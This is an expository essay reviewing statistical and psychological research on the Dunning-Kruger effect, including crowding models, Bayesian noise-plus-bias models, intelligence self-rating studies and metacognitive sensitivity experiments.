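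People might instead answer with the position that seems most likely. A driver who had no accident would give the middle of the top third, the 83rd percentile, and one who had an accident would give the 17th. The average guess would be the 57th percentile, even though nobody had reasoned badly. Some of the optimism in these studies could come from answers of this kind, since people asked for "your percentile" aren't told which kind of answer to give.

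Bets avoid this ambiguity. Benoît and colleagues gave people an easy quiz of 20 maths and logic puzzles and offered them several choices. In one, they could either win $10 if they scored in the top 30% or take a 50% chance of winning $10 by drawing a poker chip from a bag. Someone who cares only about the money should bet on her score only if she thinks she has at least a 50% chance of being in the top 30%. The formula implies that at most 60% of people could reasonably bet on their scores.

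Benoît, Dubra and Moore reported no evidence of real overconfidence in their 2008 paper, but they did find some in the published article (2015). In two experiments with easy quizzes, people overplaced themselves more than correct reasoning could explain, at least if they cared only about money. Someone who enjoys backing herself might accept a slightly worse bet for that reason. But the most natural reading is that many people rate themselves above average for good reasons and that some overconfidence remains.

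### Crowding at the bottom of a selective class

The economists Marian Krajč and Andreas Ortmann thought the choice of participants could explain the lopsided errors. In *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?* (Krajč and Ortmann, 2007), a working paper published as an article the next year, they pointed out that Kruger and Dunning had studied students at Cornell, which accepted only 29% of its applicants. Such students come from the far upper end of the general range of ability, where people become rarer as ability rises, so a class of them will have many students close together near the bottom and a few far above them.

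Grades did little to show these students where they ranked. Between 1965 and 2000, As rose from 17.5% to 40% of all grades at Cornell. Krajč and Ortmann argued that an outstanding student can still tell that she is near the top, but an average student has much the same grades as many others. In their view, unskilled students therefore have a harder time estimating their rank, even if they are just as good at judging themselves.

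Their model adds a random error, drawn from the same bell curve for everyone, to each person's real ability. They illustrated it with 15 students at four levels of skill. A student's guess is most likely to be correct, but it can be off by one or two levels. The averages in this table follow from their probabilities.

| Level of skill | Students | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 8 | 1.74 | +0.74 |
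| 2 | 4 | 2.30 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.70 | −0.30 |
| 4 (highest) | 1 | 3.26 | −0.74 |

Students at the lowest level can't guess any lower, so all their errors are too high. The same happens in reverse at the top, but only one student is there. The average guess for the whole class is 2.12, when the true average is 1.73. (The working paper prints different averages, which don't match its own table.)

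The errors become lopsided when the class is divided into quarters. Students in the bottom quarter are all at level 1 and guess 0.74 too high. The top quarter has to include students from levels 2 and 3, whose errors are smaller or in the other direction, so its average guess is only about 0.30 too low. Krajč and Ortmann reproduced all the main features of the Dunning-Kruger pattern with a smoother version of the model that had 101 levels.

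This explanation is attractive partly because it doesn't assume general optimism. Krajč and Ortmann objected that Krueger and Mueller had used the better-than-average effect to explain the pattern, when the effect itself needs explaining. In Krajč and Ortmann's model, people guess too high on average only because so many are near the bottom.

But these guesses are probably not fully reasonable. In the example, 44% of the students who place themselves at level 3 are really at level 1, and only 19% are at level 3. A student who knew how many classmates were at each level should use Bayes' rule to lower her guess. Krajč and Ortmann describe the errors as unbiased judgements based on biased information, which is a better description of first-year students who don't yet know their classmates than of people who have had time to learn.

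They proposed testing this by asking students about their standing early and late in a semester. The Prague study by Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin later found that low scorers did become much more accurate. The evidence from chess fits less well. Krajč and Ortmann suggested that ratings let players judge their standing reasonably accurately, but the large survey of chess players found that those with low ratings still overestimated themselves.

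### The reply by Schlösser, Dunning, Johnson and Kruger

Krajč and Ortmann had not compared their model with real data. Kruger and Dunning did so with two colleagues in three studies. *How unaware are the unskilled?* (Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues, 2013) examined whether the data that show the Dunning-Kruger pattern meet the model's assumptions, including the crowding near the bottom. It also applied the model to a data set that did meet them, to see whether the model would predict the errors people had made.

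The model did not predict poor performers' mistakes about themselves. According to Jansen and colleagues, the team also showed that the model's statistical assumptions didn't fit the data from the 1999 paper. This is a serious problem, because the model was meant mainly to explain why the unskilled overestimate themselves so much.

The model did much better for top performers. Schlösser and colleagues noted the odd consequence that Kruger and Dunning, who theorized that skilled people judge themselves well, may have underestimated how accurately top performers do so.

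The result counts against crowding as the main cause of low scorers' errors. It does not show that low scorers judge themselves less accurately than others, because Krajč and Ortmann's model is only one way equally accurate people could produce the pattern. Their model does not include a shared tendency to guess high, for example, which is central to the noise-plus-bias model.

### Two models of how people judge their answers

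Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths compared the explanations more directly, using two models. Both assume that people start with a prior and update it using Bayes' rule, but only the second assumes that low scorers are worse at telling whether their answers are right. Comparing the models tests whether this extra assumption is needed to explain low scorers' errors.

The models start from a standard formula in educational testing. If θ is a person's ability and β is the difficulty of a question, then

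chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. People don't know for certain which of their answers were right, however, so the models include ε, the probability of misjudging an answer:

chance that an answer seems right = (1 − ε) × chance that it is right + ε × chance that it is wrong.

Suppose ε is 0.4. A student who got 16 out of 20 questions right will think, on average, that about 11 of her answers were right. One who got 6 right will think that about 9 were. Their real scores differ by 10 points, but their impressions differ by only 2.

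Each person begins with a prior about her ability and the difficulty of the questions, and combines it with her impressions of her answers. The models also allow for lucky guesses, which succeed one time in five on a question with five options. The larger ε is, the less informative her impressions are and the closer her estimate stays to her prior.

In the second model, ε falls in a straight line as the score rises:

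ε = ε₀ − α × (score / maximum score).

If α is zero, this becomes the first model. A positive α means low scorers have weaker evidence about their own performance, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies.

Jansen and colleagues call both models rational, but only in the limited sense that people draw the right conclusions from their priors, whether or not they have good reasons for those priors. A student who has always had an inflated opinion of her grammar can be rational in this sense and still overestimate herself on every test.

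### Seven thousand tests of grammar and logic

The two models make nearly the same predictions except for people with very low or very high scores. Jansen and colleagues estimated from pilot data that even a study with 4,000 people would favour the second model only about 82 to 85% of the time. Kruger and Dunning's studies were far too small to distinguish the two models.

In June 2019, the researchers recruited nearly 4,000 people for each of two studies through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants answered 20 grammar or logic questions that were as close as possible to Kruger and Dunning's originals, then estimated how many they got right. To avoid mistaking careless participants for unskilled ones, the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or finished in under five minutes. They then looked for the version of each model that best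 matched people's estimates.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score, out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimated score | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Model 1: chance of misjudging an answer | 40% | 45% |
| Model 2: same chance for someone with no right answers | 45% | 50% |
| Model 2: same chance for someone with a perfect score | 35% | 35% |

The second model fitted better in both studies. The researchers compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra adjustable numbers. A lower score is better, and a difference of more than 10 usually counts as very strong evidence. The second model's score was lower by 29 for grammar and 49 for logic. A curved line also fitted the estimates better than a straight one, as the second model predicts.

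Evidence for a difference can be strong even when the difference is small. Based on the total squared errors and the number of people, the first model's predictions for grammar were typically off by 3.76 points out of 20, and the second model's by 3.74. For logic, the figures were 3.97 and 3.94. People with the same score gave such different estimates that neither model could predict an individual's guess well.

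Going by the best-fitting estimates, everyone seems to have been bad at telling which of their answers were right. On the logic test, someone who got 5 questions right would misjudge about 46% of her answers, and someone who got 15 right would misjudge about 39%, compared with 50% for pure guesswork. Burson, Larrick and Klayman similarly found, with far fewer people, that skilled people may know slightly more about their standing but nobody knows much about it.

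The results therefore support one part of the unskilled-unaware hypothesis, that poor performers are less able to tell whether their answers are right. They don't support this as the main reason for the pattern, because noise and priors alone produce most of it in the first model. The second model keeps both and adds a modest difference in insight.

The models also describe a different kind of ignorance from the one Kruger and Dunning emphasised. In Kruger and Dunning's account, a wrong answer looks right to someone who doesn't know the rule, so her impressions mislead her. In the models, people take into account how unreliable their impressions are. Someone with an ε of 0.5 learns nothing from her impressions and falls back on her earlier opinion of herself. That fits the weak students in Miller and Geraci's study, who made high predictions with little confidence, better than it fits people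 who follow a wrong rule with complete conviction.

The data can't establish that ε is what varies. Jansen and colleagues showed that a stronger prior has almost the same effect as a larger ε, because both make people's estimates respond less to how well they did. Low scorers might be worse at recognising mistakes, or they might hold more firmly to what they already believed. The researchers therefore concluded, more cautiously, that low scorers are less sensitive to evidence.

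The analysis is also weak at the extremes of the scale. Someone who guessed every answer would get 4 out of 20 on average, so differences between scores below 4 are mostly luck, and estimates should level off there however much insight people have. The models allow for guessing, but this may solve only part of the problem, and very few people scored that low. The analysis used only estimates of scores, so it doesn't show whether low scorers are worse at judging their rank. It also infers each person's insight from a single overall estimate, not from their confidence in individual answers.

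### The same logic questions with an AI assistant

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*), gave the logic questions to 246 people who had to consult ChatGPT-4o on each one. Participants averaged 13.0 out of 20, compared with 9.5 for Jansen's participants, but thought they had scored 16.5. The researchers reported that the Dunning-Kruger effect had disappeared, and found the same in a second study, in which they paid people for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. They meant that a shared upward bias was enough to explain the AI users' estimates in their statistical model, while people without AI also showed the flattening that comes from noisy self-knowledge. In the raw scores, the lowest group still overestimated themselves by 4.5 points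 and the highest by only 1.7. Using ChatGPT had also made people's scores more alike, so their estimates had less variation in skill to follow. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people similarly skilled but still unaware of how they had done, rather than giving the weaker ones more insight.

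## Does judgement itself get worse as skill falls?

A quartile plot looks much the same whether unskilled people are especially poor judges of themselves or everyone is equally poor. Because it plots group averages, it also doesn't show how many individuals judged themselves well. On Social Science Space, Eric Gaze, who teaches mathematics, describes students who took a 25-question science test and marked each answer "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". Among those who scored in the bottom quarter, 16.5% significantly overestimated their scores, 3.9% significantly underestimated them, and the rest, about 80%, were roughly right. These figures depend on how large an error counts as significant.

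### Scatter and bend

A graph can show each person as a dot, with scores along the bottom and self-estimates up the side. If everyone makes equally large random errors and shares the same bias, the dots will scatter evenly around a straight line from one end to the other, though the line may be nearly flat or too high.

If unskilled people are worse judges, the dots should scatter more widely at the low end of the graph, as Burson, Larrick and Klayman's equation for the unskilled-unaware hypothesis implies. The line should also be nearly flat at low scores and become steeper as scores rise.

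Both signs can mislead. Scatter at the low end is a sign of poor judgement only if people who can't judge themselves give very different answers. They might instead all give the same safe answer, such as "a bit above average", which would put the dots close together. A bend in the line is better evidence, but a test that measures less skilled people less reliably could also flatten the low end.

### Ratings of general intelligence

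Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed both tests in 2020, in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*. They asked 929 people from the general community to rate their intelligence by marking one of 25 boxes, and then gave them an intelligence test. A quartile plot of the results showed the usual pattern, according to Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*

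The individual data did not support the hypothesis that less intelligent people judge themselves less accurately. Gignac and Zajenkowski used a Glejser test, which correlated IQ with how far each person's self-rating lay, in either direction, from the line relating self-ratings to IQ. If the hypothesis were true, the correlation should be clearly negative, but it was −0.05. The relationship between self-ratings and IQ was also linear.

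Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the boxes into IQ scores by setting the lowest box at 40 and adding 5 points for each further box, up to 160. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023), the philosopher Avram Hiller objected that participants had probably meant something closer to a percentile. Someone who marks box 20 presumably thinks she is more intelligent than roughly 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. Gignac and Zajenkowski recorded her answer as 135, a score that only about one person in a hundred reaches.

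| Box marked | IQ recorded | IQ if the box stands for a percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 86 |
| 10 | 85 | 95 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 112 |
| 25 | 160 | 131 |

Hiller thought this conversion had made low scorers' overestimates look too small and high scorers' too large. But both tests use a person's distance from the fitted line, not from her real IQ. Multiplying every box number by 5 and adding 35 changes neither the correlation nor the shape of the line, so the unconverted box numbers would have given the same results.

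The conversion matters only if the boxes are not equal steps. On Hiller's reading, moving up one box from the middle adds 1.5 IQ points, while moving from box 24 to box 25 adds 7.5. If most people mark boxes above the middle, stretching the scale this way would help bend the line upwards, as the hypothesis predicts. It would also spread out the highest answers, making high scorers look like the worse judges on the test of scatter.

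In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski re-analysed their data with Hiller's conversion and again found no evidence for the hypothesis. Hiller had also recommended asking people to estimate their percentile. Gignac and Zajenkowski found one study of intelligence that had done so, and its results largely failed to show a bend.

In a 2026 interview with Nautilus, Dunning criticised a study of this design for assuming that people who marked 25 thought they had an IQ of 160. The result did not depend on that assumption, which weakens that objection.

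A more basic limitation is that participants rated themselves before answering any questions. Kruger and Dunning's explanation is about people failing to notice their wrong answers. How people rate their general intelligence depends more on school marks, other people's remarks and the company they keep. The study is good evidence that less intelligent people don't especially misjudge their own intelligence, but weaker evidence about whether they can recognise their mistakes.

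### Evidence for a slight bend

Hofer and her colleagues avoided the problem with the boxes by showing 281 people, mostly university students, the bell curve of IQ scores and asking them to place themselves on it. The participants then took tests of verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence. Quartile plots showed the Dunning-Kruger pattern for verbal, spatial and general intelligence, but the tests for scatter and bend were mostly negative. The correlation between IQ and the size of the misjudgement was −0.06 for general intelligence, 0.04 for numerical and 0.03 for spatial.

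Verbal intelligence was the exception, with a correlation of −0.17 and some sign of a bend, though a more careful analysis did not confirm the bend. The verbal test was the least reliable of the three, and few of these students probably scored low on any of them. Hofer and colleagues therefore called their support for the hypothesis tentative. They also report that Gignac found the same contrast for financial knowledge in 2022, where a quartile plot showed the usual pattern but there was no sign of uneven scatter or a bend.

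A small bend is hard to detect in a few hundred people, but larger studies have found one. Curtis Dunkel, Joseph Nedelec and Dimitri van der Linden (2023) replied to Gignac and Zajenkowski with data from Add Health, a nationally representative survey of young people in the United States, and found a modest effect. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) reports that the bend improved the prediction of people's self-ratings by 1.1%, less than the 2 to 4% that Gignac and Zajenkowski had suggested as the smallest effect worth taking seriously.

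Dunkel and his colleagues used a rough measure of self-assessed intelligence that combined two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four. Hiller pointed out that nobody knows whether the steps between such answers are equal. If "very intelligent" is a bigger step up from "moderately intelligent" than "moderately" is from "slightly", a line that looks straight could be curved, or the reverse.

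Adamecz and her colleagues used better measures of ability. They studied 4,429 people from a survey of everyone born in Britain in one week of 1970. They measured ability by combining 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and self-assessed ability by combining seven answers given at ages 10 and 16 to questions such as whether the children were good at mathematics or whether "I am clever" applied to them.

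The line was clearly bent. With both measures in standard deviations, the fitted curve is

self-rating = −0.119 + 0.553 × ability + 0.119 × ability².

Children's self-ratings rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of ability around the 12th percentile, and by about 0.83, three times as much, around the 88th. We would expect this if more able children judged their own ability much better than less able ones. Girls rated themselves about 0.28 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability, but the curve relating self-ratings to ability had nearly the same shape for both.

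Yet the bend added little to the overall fit. A straight line explained 25.0% of the variation in self-ratings, and the curve explained 27.6%. Adamecz and her colleagues describe this as a 10% improvement, since the gain of 2.6 points is about a tenth of 25, and conclude that the effect may be larger than researchers had thought. If the 1.1% in the American study is a share of all the variation, the British figure to compare it with is 2.6%.

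The bend also depended on the scale. The improvement fell to about 2% when the researchers used percentiles instead of standardised scores, so some of the bend may come from the way they turned answers such as "yes", "no" and "I don't know" into numbers. As in Gignac and Zajenkowski's study, the children were describing themselves in general, so the curve that Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths found in estimates of test scores is more directly relevant. That curve was also slight.

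### The ends of the scale

A line can also bend near the ends of the scale, where large errors are possible in only one direction. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that this is enough to produce the whole pattern, so no psychological explanation is needed.

Researchers studied 665 students in Moscow taking a two-part statistics exam. After the first part, the students predicted their grade for the whole exam on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who came within 3 points earned a bonus point. The researchers adjusted the predictions so that the average prediction in each year matched the average grade. In their model, each prediction is the student's real grade plus a random error. If the error would take the prediction below 0 or above 100, the student gives a less extreme number instead. The model produces an S-shaped curve, with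 predictions that are too high for students with the lowest grades and too low for those with the highest.

However, the limits matter only for students near the ends of the scale. The average grade was about 40, and predictions typically missed by about 13 points, so an average student's prediction would have to miss by three times the usual amount to reach 0. With errors of the usual size, the model fitted weak students well but strong ones less well. It fitted all of them closely only when the researchers set the typical error at about 30 points, more than twice the error in the students' actual predictions.

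The limits also explain little of the error in Kruger and Dunning's studies. If students at the 12th percentile guess correctly on average but typically miss by 20 points, changing every guess below 0 to 0 raises their average guess from 12 to about 15. The bottom quarters in those studies placed themselves between the 50s and the high 60s, which is 40 or 50 points too high. The limits are still a good reason to be careful about a slight bend.

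### Confidence in single answers

Researchers can use confidence ratings for each question to measure metacognitive sensitivity and metacognitive bias separately. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is her general tendency towards high or low confidence. To measure bias, researchers calculate her average confidence when she is right and her average confidence when she is wrong, then take the midpoint of the two. This way, she doesn't get a higher figure merely for answering more questions correctly.

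Suppose Lena and Omar rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Lena averages 3.5 when she is right and 1.5 when she is wrong. Omar averages 2.6 and 2.4. Both have a bias of 2.5, but Lena's ratings are a much better guide to which of her answers are correct.

Omar may have low sensitivity only because he finds the questions hard. Someone with only a faint idea of which answer is right must rely on that same faint idea to judge whether they chose correctly. Metacognitive efficiency accounts for this by comparing a person's sensitivity with their performance.

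On a task with two options, researchers often express performance as a number called *d′* ("d-prime"). It is 0 for pure guessing and, for someone who favours neither option, about 1 at 69% correct and about 2 at 84% correct. Researchers then work out what *d′* a perfect judge of her own answers would need to produce the same confidence ratings. They use this number, called *meta-d′*, as the measure of sensitivity. Efficiency is *meta-d′* divided by *d′*.

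| Person | Right answers | Performance (*d′*) | Sensitivity (*meta-d′*) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 84% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Omar | 69% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nadia | 84% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Omar's and Nadia's ratings are equally poor at predicting whether their answers are right. Omar knows little but uses all of it when he judges himself, while Nadia knows more but uses only half of it. Unskilled people may just lack information, like Omar, or they may also be worse at using what they know to judge themselves, like Nadia.

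### Pointing at dots

Robert McIntosh and his colleagues at Edinburgh first tried this approach on very simple tasks. In *Wise Up* (McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues, 2019), people pointed at a dot or recalled where it had been, and said after each attempt whether they thought they had hit it. The researchers measured skill in an earlier set of attempts, so the same luck could not affect both a person's measured skill and the error in their estimate.

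Less skilled people were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But this difference explained little of the Dunning-Kruger pattern, which came mainly from how well people had performed.

In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone succeeded equally often. The less skilled people still had less insight, but they no longer overestimated themselves more than the others. This is strong evidence that poor insight alone does not cause the pattern. If poor insight made people overlook their failures, those with the least insight should have overestimated themselves the most even when everyone failed equally often. They may also have overlooked their successes, so that the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

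The tasks are a weak point, because Kruger and Dunning limited their explanation to skills that consist mainly of knowledge, such as grammar. Pointing at a dot depends more on physical skill, as golf does.

### Ninety matrix puzzles

The team therefore repeated the test on a reasoning task in the 2022 study *Skill and self-knowledge*. It was a Registered Report, which means the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. They tested 151 current and former university students on puzzles showing a three-by-three grid with one shape missing. Participants chose which of two shapes completed the grid, and each puzzle disappeared after 17 seconds.

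The researchers measured participants' skill with 48 puzzles. Participants then solved another 90, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each one, and estimated their score and rank on those 90. The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared for both estimates, with less skilled people overestimating themselves more. Skill correlated at −0.57 with errors about rank and at −0.43 with errors about scores.

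Dunning told Nautilus that the standard corrections for regression to the mean dampen the effect "only a little", and made a similar point in a 2025 talk. This experiment partly supports him, since the pattern persisted with a separate measure of skill. But regression due to people's uncertainty remained, because their estimates of their rank correlated at only 0.43 with their actual performance.

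The confidence ratings gave a more detailed picture.

| Measure | Correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Efficiency | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

People who solved fewer puzzles were clearly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they were no less efficient, so they resembled Omar more than Nadia. This result calls for caution because efficiency is calculated by dividing by *d′*. Chance errors that make *d′* too high also make efficiency too low, which pushes the correlation downwards and could hide a small advantage for skilled people.

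The positive correlation for bias means poor performers were less confident, even after the researchers allowed for how many answers were right. Everyone was about equally unsure when they got a puzzle wrong, with average ratings below 2.5. Good performers were much more confident when they got one right.

The poorest performers may still have been too confident, since they did barely better than guessing but gave an average rating of 2.3, close to the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues reply that the best performers gave about the same rating when they got a puzzle wrong, so people seem to choose ratings around 2.3 when they are truly unsure. The comparison is reasonable, but the ratings had no exact meaning. If the researchers had asked for the percentage chance of being right, they could have checked directly whether the poorest performers gave answers near 50%.

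### What caused the overestimates

McIntosh and his colleagues used path analysis to find out what produced the pattern. This method divides a correlation into parts that run through different measurements. In the next table, a negative number means that a part contributes to the pattern, and a positive number means that it weakens the pattern.

| Errors about | Whole relationship with skill | Part through performance | Part through metacognition |
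|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | −0.54 | −0.68 | +0.14 |
| Score | −0.30 | −0.45 | +0.15 |

If poor insight made unskilled people overestimate themselves, the last column should be negative. The researchers concluded that they had refuted the dual-burden account.

The path analysis alone does not justify such a strong conclusion. The error is a person's estimate minus her performance, so if estimates hardly vary, the error will depend mostly on performance simply because of how it is calculated. The analysis does not explain why estimates vary so little. It might also miss one effect of poor insight. A person who can't tell how she did may guess near the middle, which is too high if she did badly and too low if she did well. The analysis tests for an effect in one direction across all participants, so these opposite errors could cancel out.

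McIntosh and his colleagues also report that a model without metacognition fitted far better, but this comparison is doubtful. They used the Akaike information criterion, on which a lower score is better. Removing a parameter from a model can lower this score by at most 2 if the data stay the same, but for errors about rank the score fell by 2,885. The simpler model must have been fitted to fewer measurements, and the criterion can't compare models fitted to different data.

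A simpler result from the same experiment supports the noise-plus-bias model more convincingly. Participants placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, which is too high, and the least skilled made the largest errors about rank. But participants underestimated their scores. On a scale where 0 stood for guessing and 100 for a perfect score, their average estimate was 62 and their actual average was 78, and the most skilled made the largest errors. The participants and their insight were the same in both cases. Only the direction of the general bias differed, and it determined which group looked unaware.

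The researchers suggest that people underestimated their scores because they did not account for practice, which had raised the average score from 56 on the first set of puzzles to 78 on the second.

### How much of the hypothesis survives

McIntosh and his colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong reading of the dual-burden account. The weak reading is that unskilled people have less information for judging their answers, and the puzzle study supports this. The strong reading adds that they are worse at using the information they have, but the study found no sign of that. The researchers consider the weak reading rather uninteresting, because someone who doesn't know enough to find the right answer naturally won't know enough to tell whether she has found it.

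Dunning told Nautilus about a study that statistically separated the ability to judge a performance from the ability to produce one, and found that high performers were no better judges. He did not name the study, though his description fits the puzzle study. But he said that "in real life, there is no separation," and that high performers had been better judges before the two abilities were separated, because expertise helped them both to perform and to judge, as the 1999 paper had proposed.

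Dunning is right that the weak version is close to what he and Kruger originally wrote. They did not claim that poor grammarians also make bad use of the grammar they know. The weak version also matters in practice, because a student deciding which topics to revise will choose badly if her confidence is, for whatever reason, a poor guide to her answers.

But Kruger and Dunning also claimed that this ignorance leads people to overestimate themselves, and Dunning's reply does not address this claim. Low sensitivity makes both successes and failures harder to recognise. The poor performers in the puzzle study were less confident than the others, and the less skilled people in the pointing study no longer overestimated themselves more than others did once they succeeded as often. If people with little information overestimate themselves because they fall back on an optimistic guess, their optimism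 explains the error as much as their ignorance does.

The puzzle study is also a poor test of cases where people are misled rather than just uncertain, such as when they follow a wrong rule. McIntosh and his colleagues regard such cases as exceptions, but they did not design their puzzles to make the wrong shape tempting.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, with questions like the bat-and-ball problem, is a better test of such cases. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, the 2021 study of tempting errors, tested 169 students in Abu Dhabi on seven such questions. Among low scorers, tempting errors predicted overestimation more strongly than other errors did. The proposed reason is that when an answer comes to mind easily, people take that as a sign that it is right. The test was very unreliable, so some low scorers were probably just unlucky, but luck does not easily explain why the kind of error mattered.

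A question that misleads most people is of little use for testing whether the least knowledgeable are the worst judges. In the talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning described asking Americans in which season the earth is closest to the sun. They were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% correctly said winter. Most people choose summer, presumably because it is warmer. The result is still good evidence that people can be confidently wrong.

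Dunning's recent research compares experts with novices. He told Nautilus that experts are better at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but that they are even more confident than novices when they are wrong. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* describes a study in which he and Yuhan Han quizzed experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident on average, apparently because they got more answers right. Performance also mattered more than insight in the puzzle study, but there good performers were no more confident than poor ones when they were wrong. The difference may be that a hard puzzle feels hard to everyone, while an expert who makes a mistake in her own field can usually think of reasons why she must be right.
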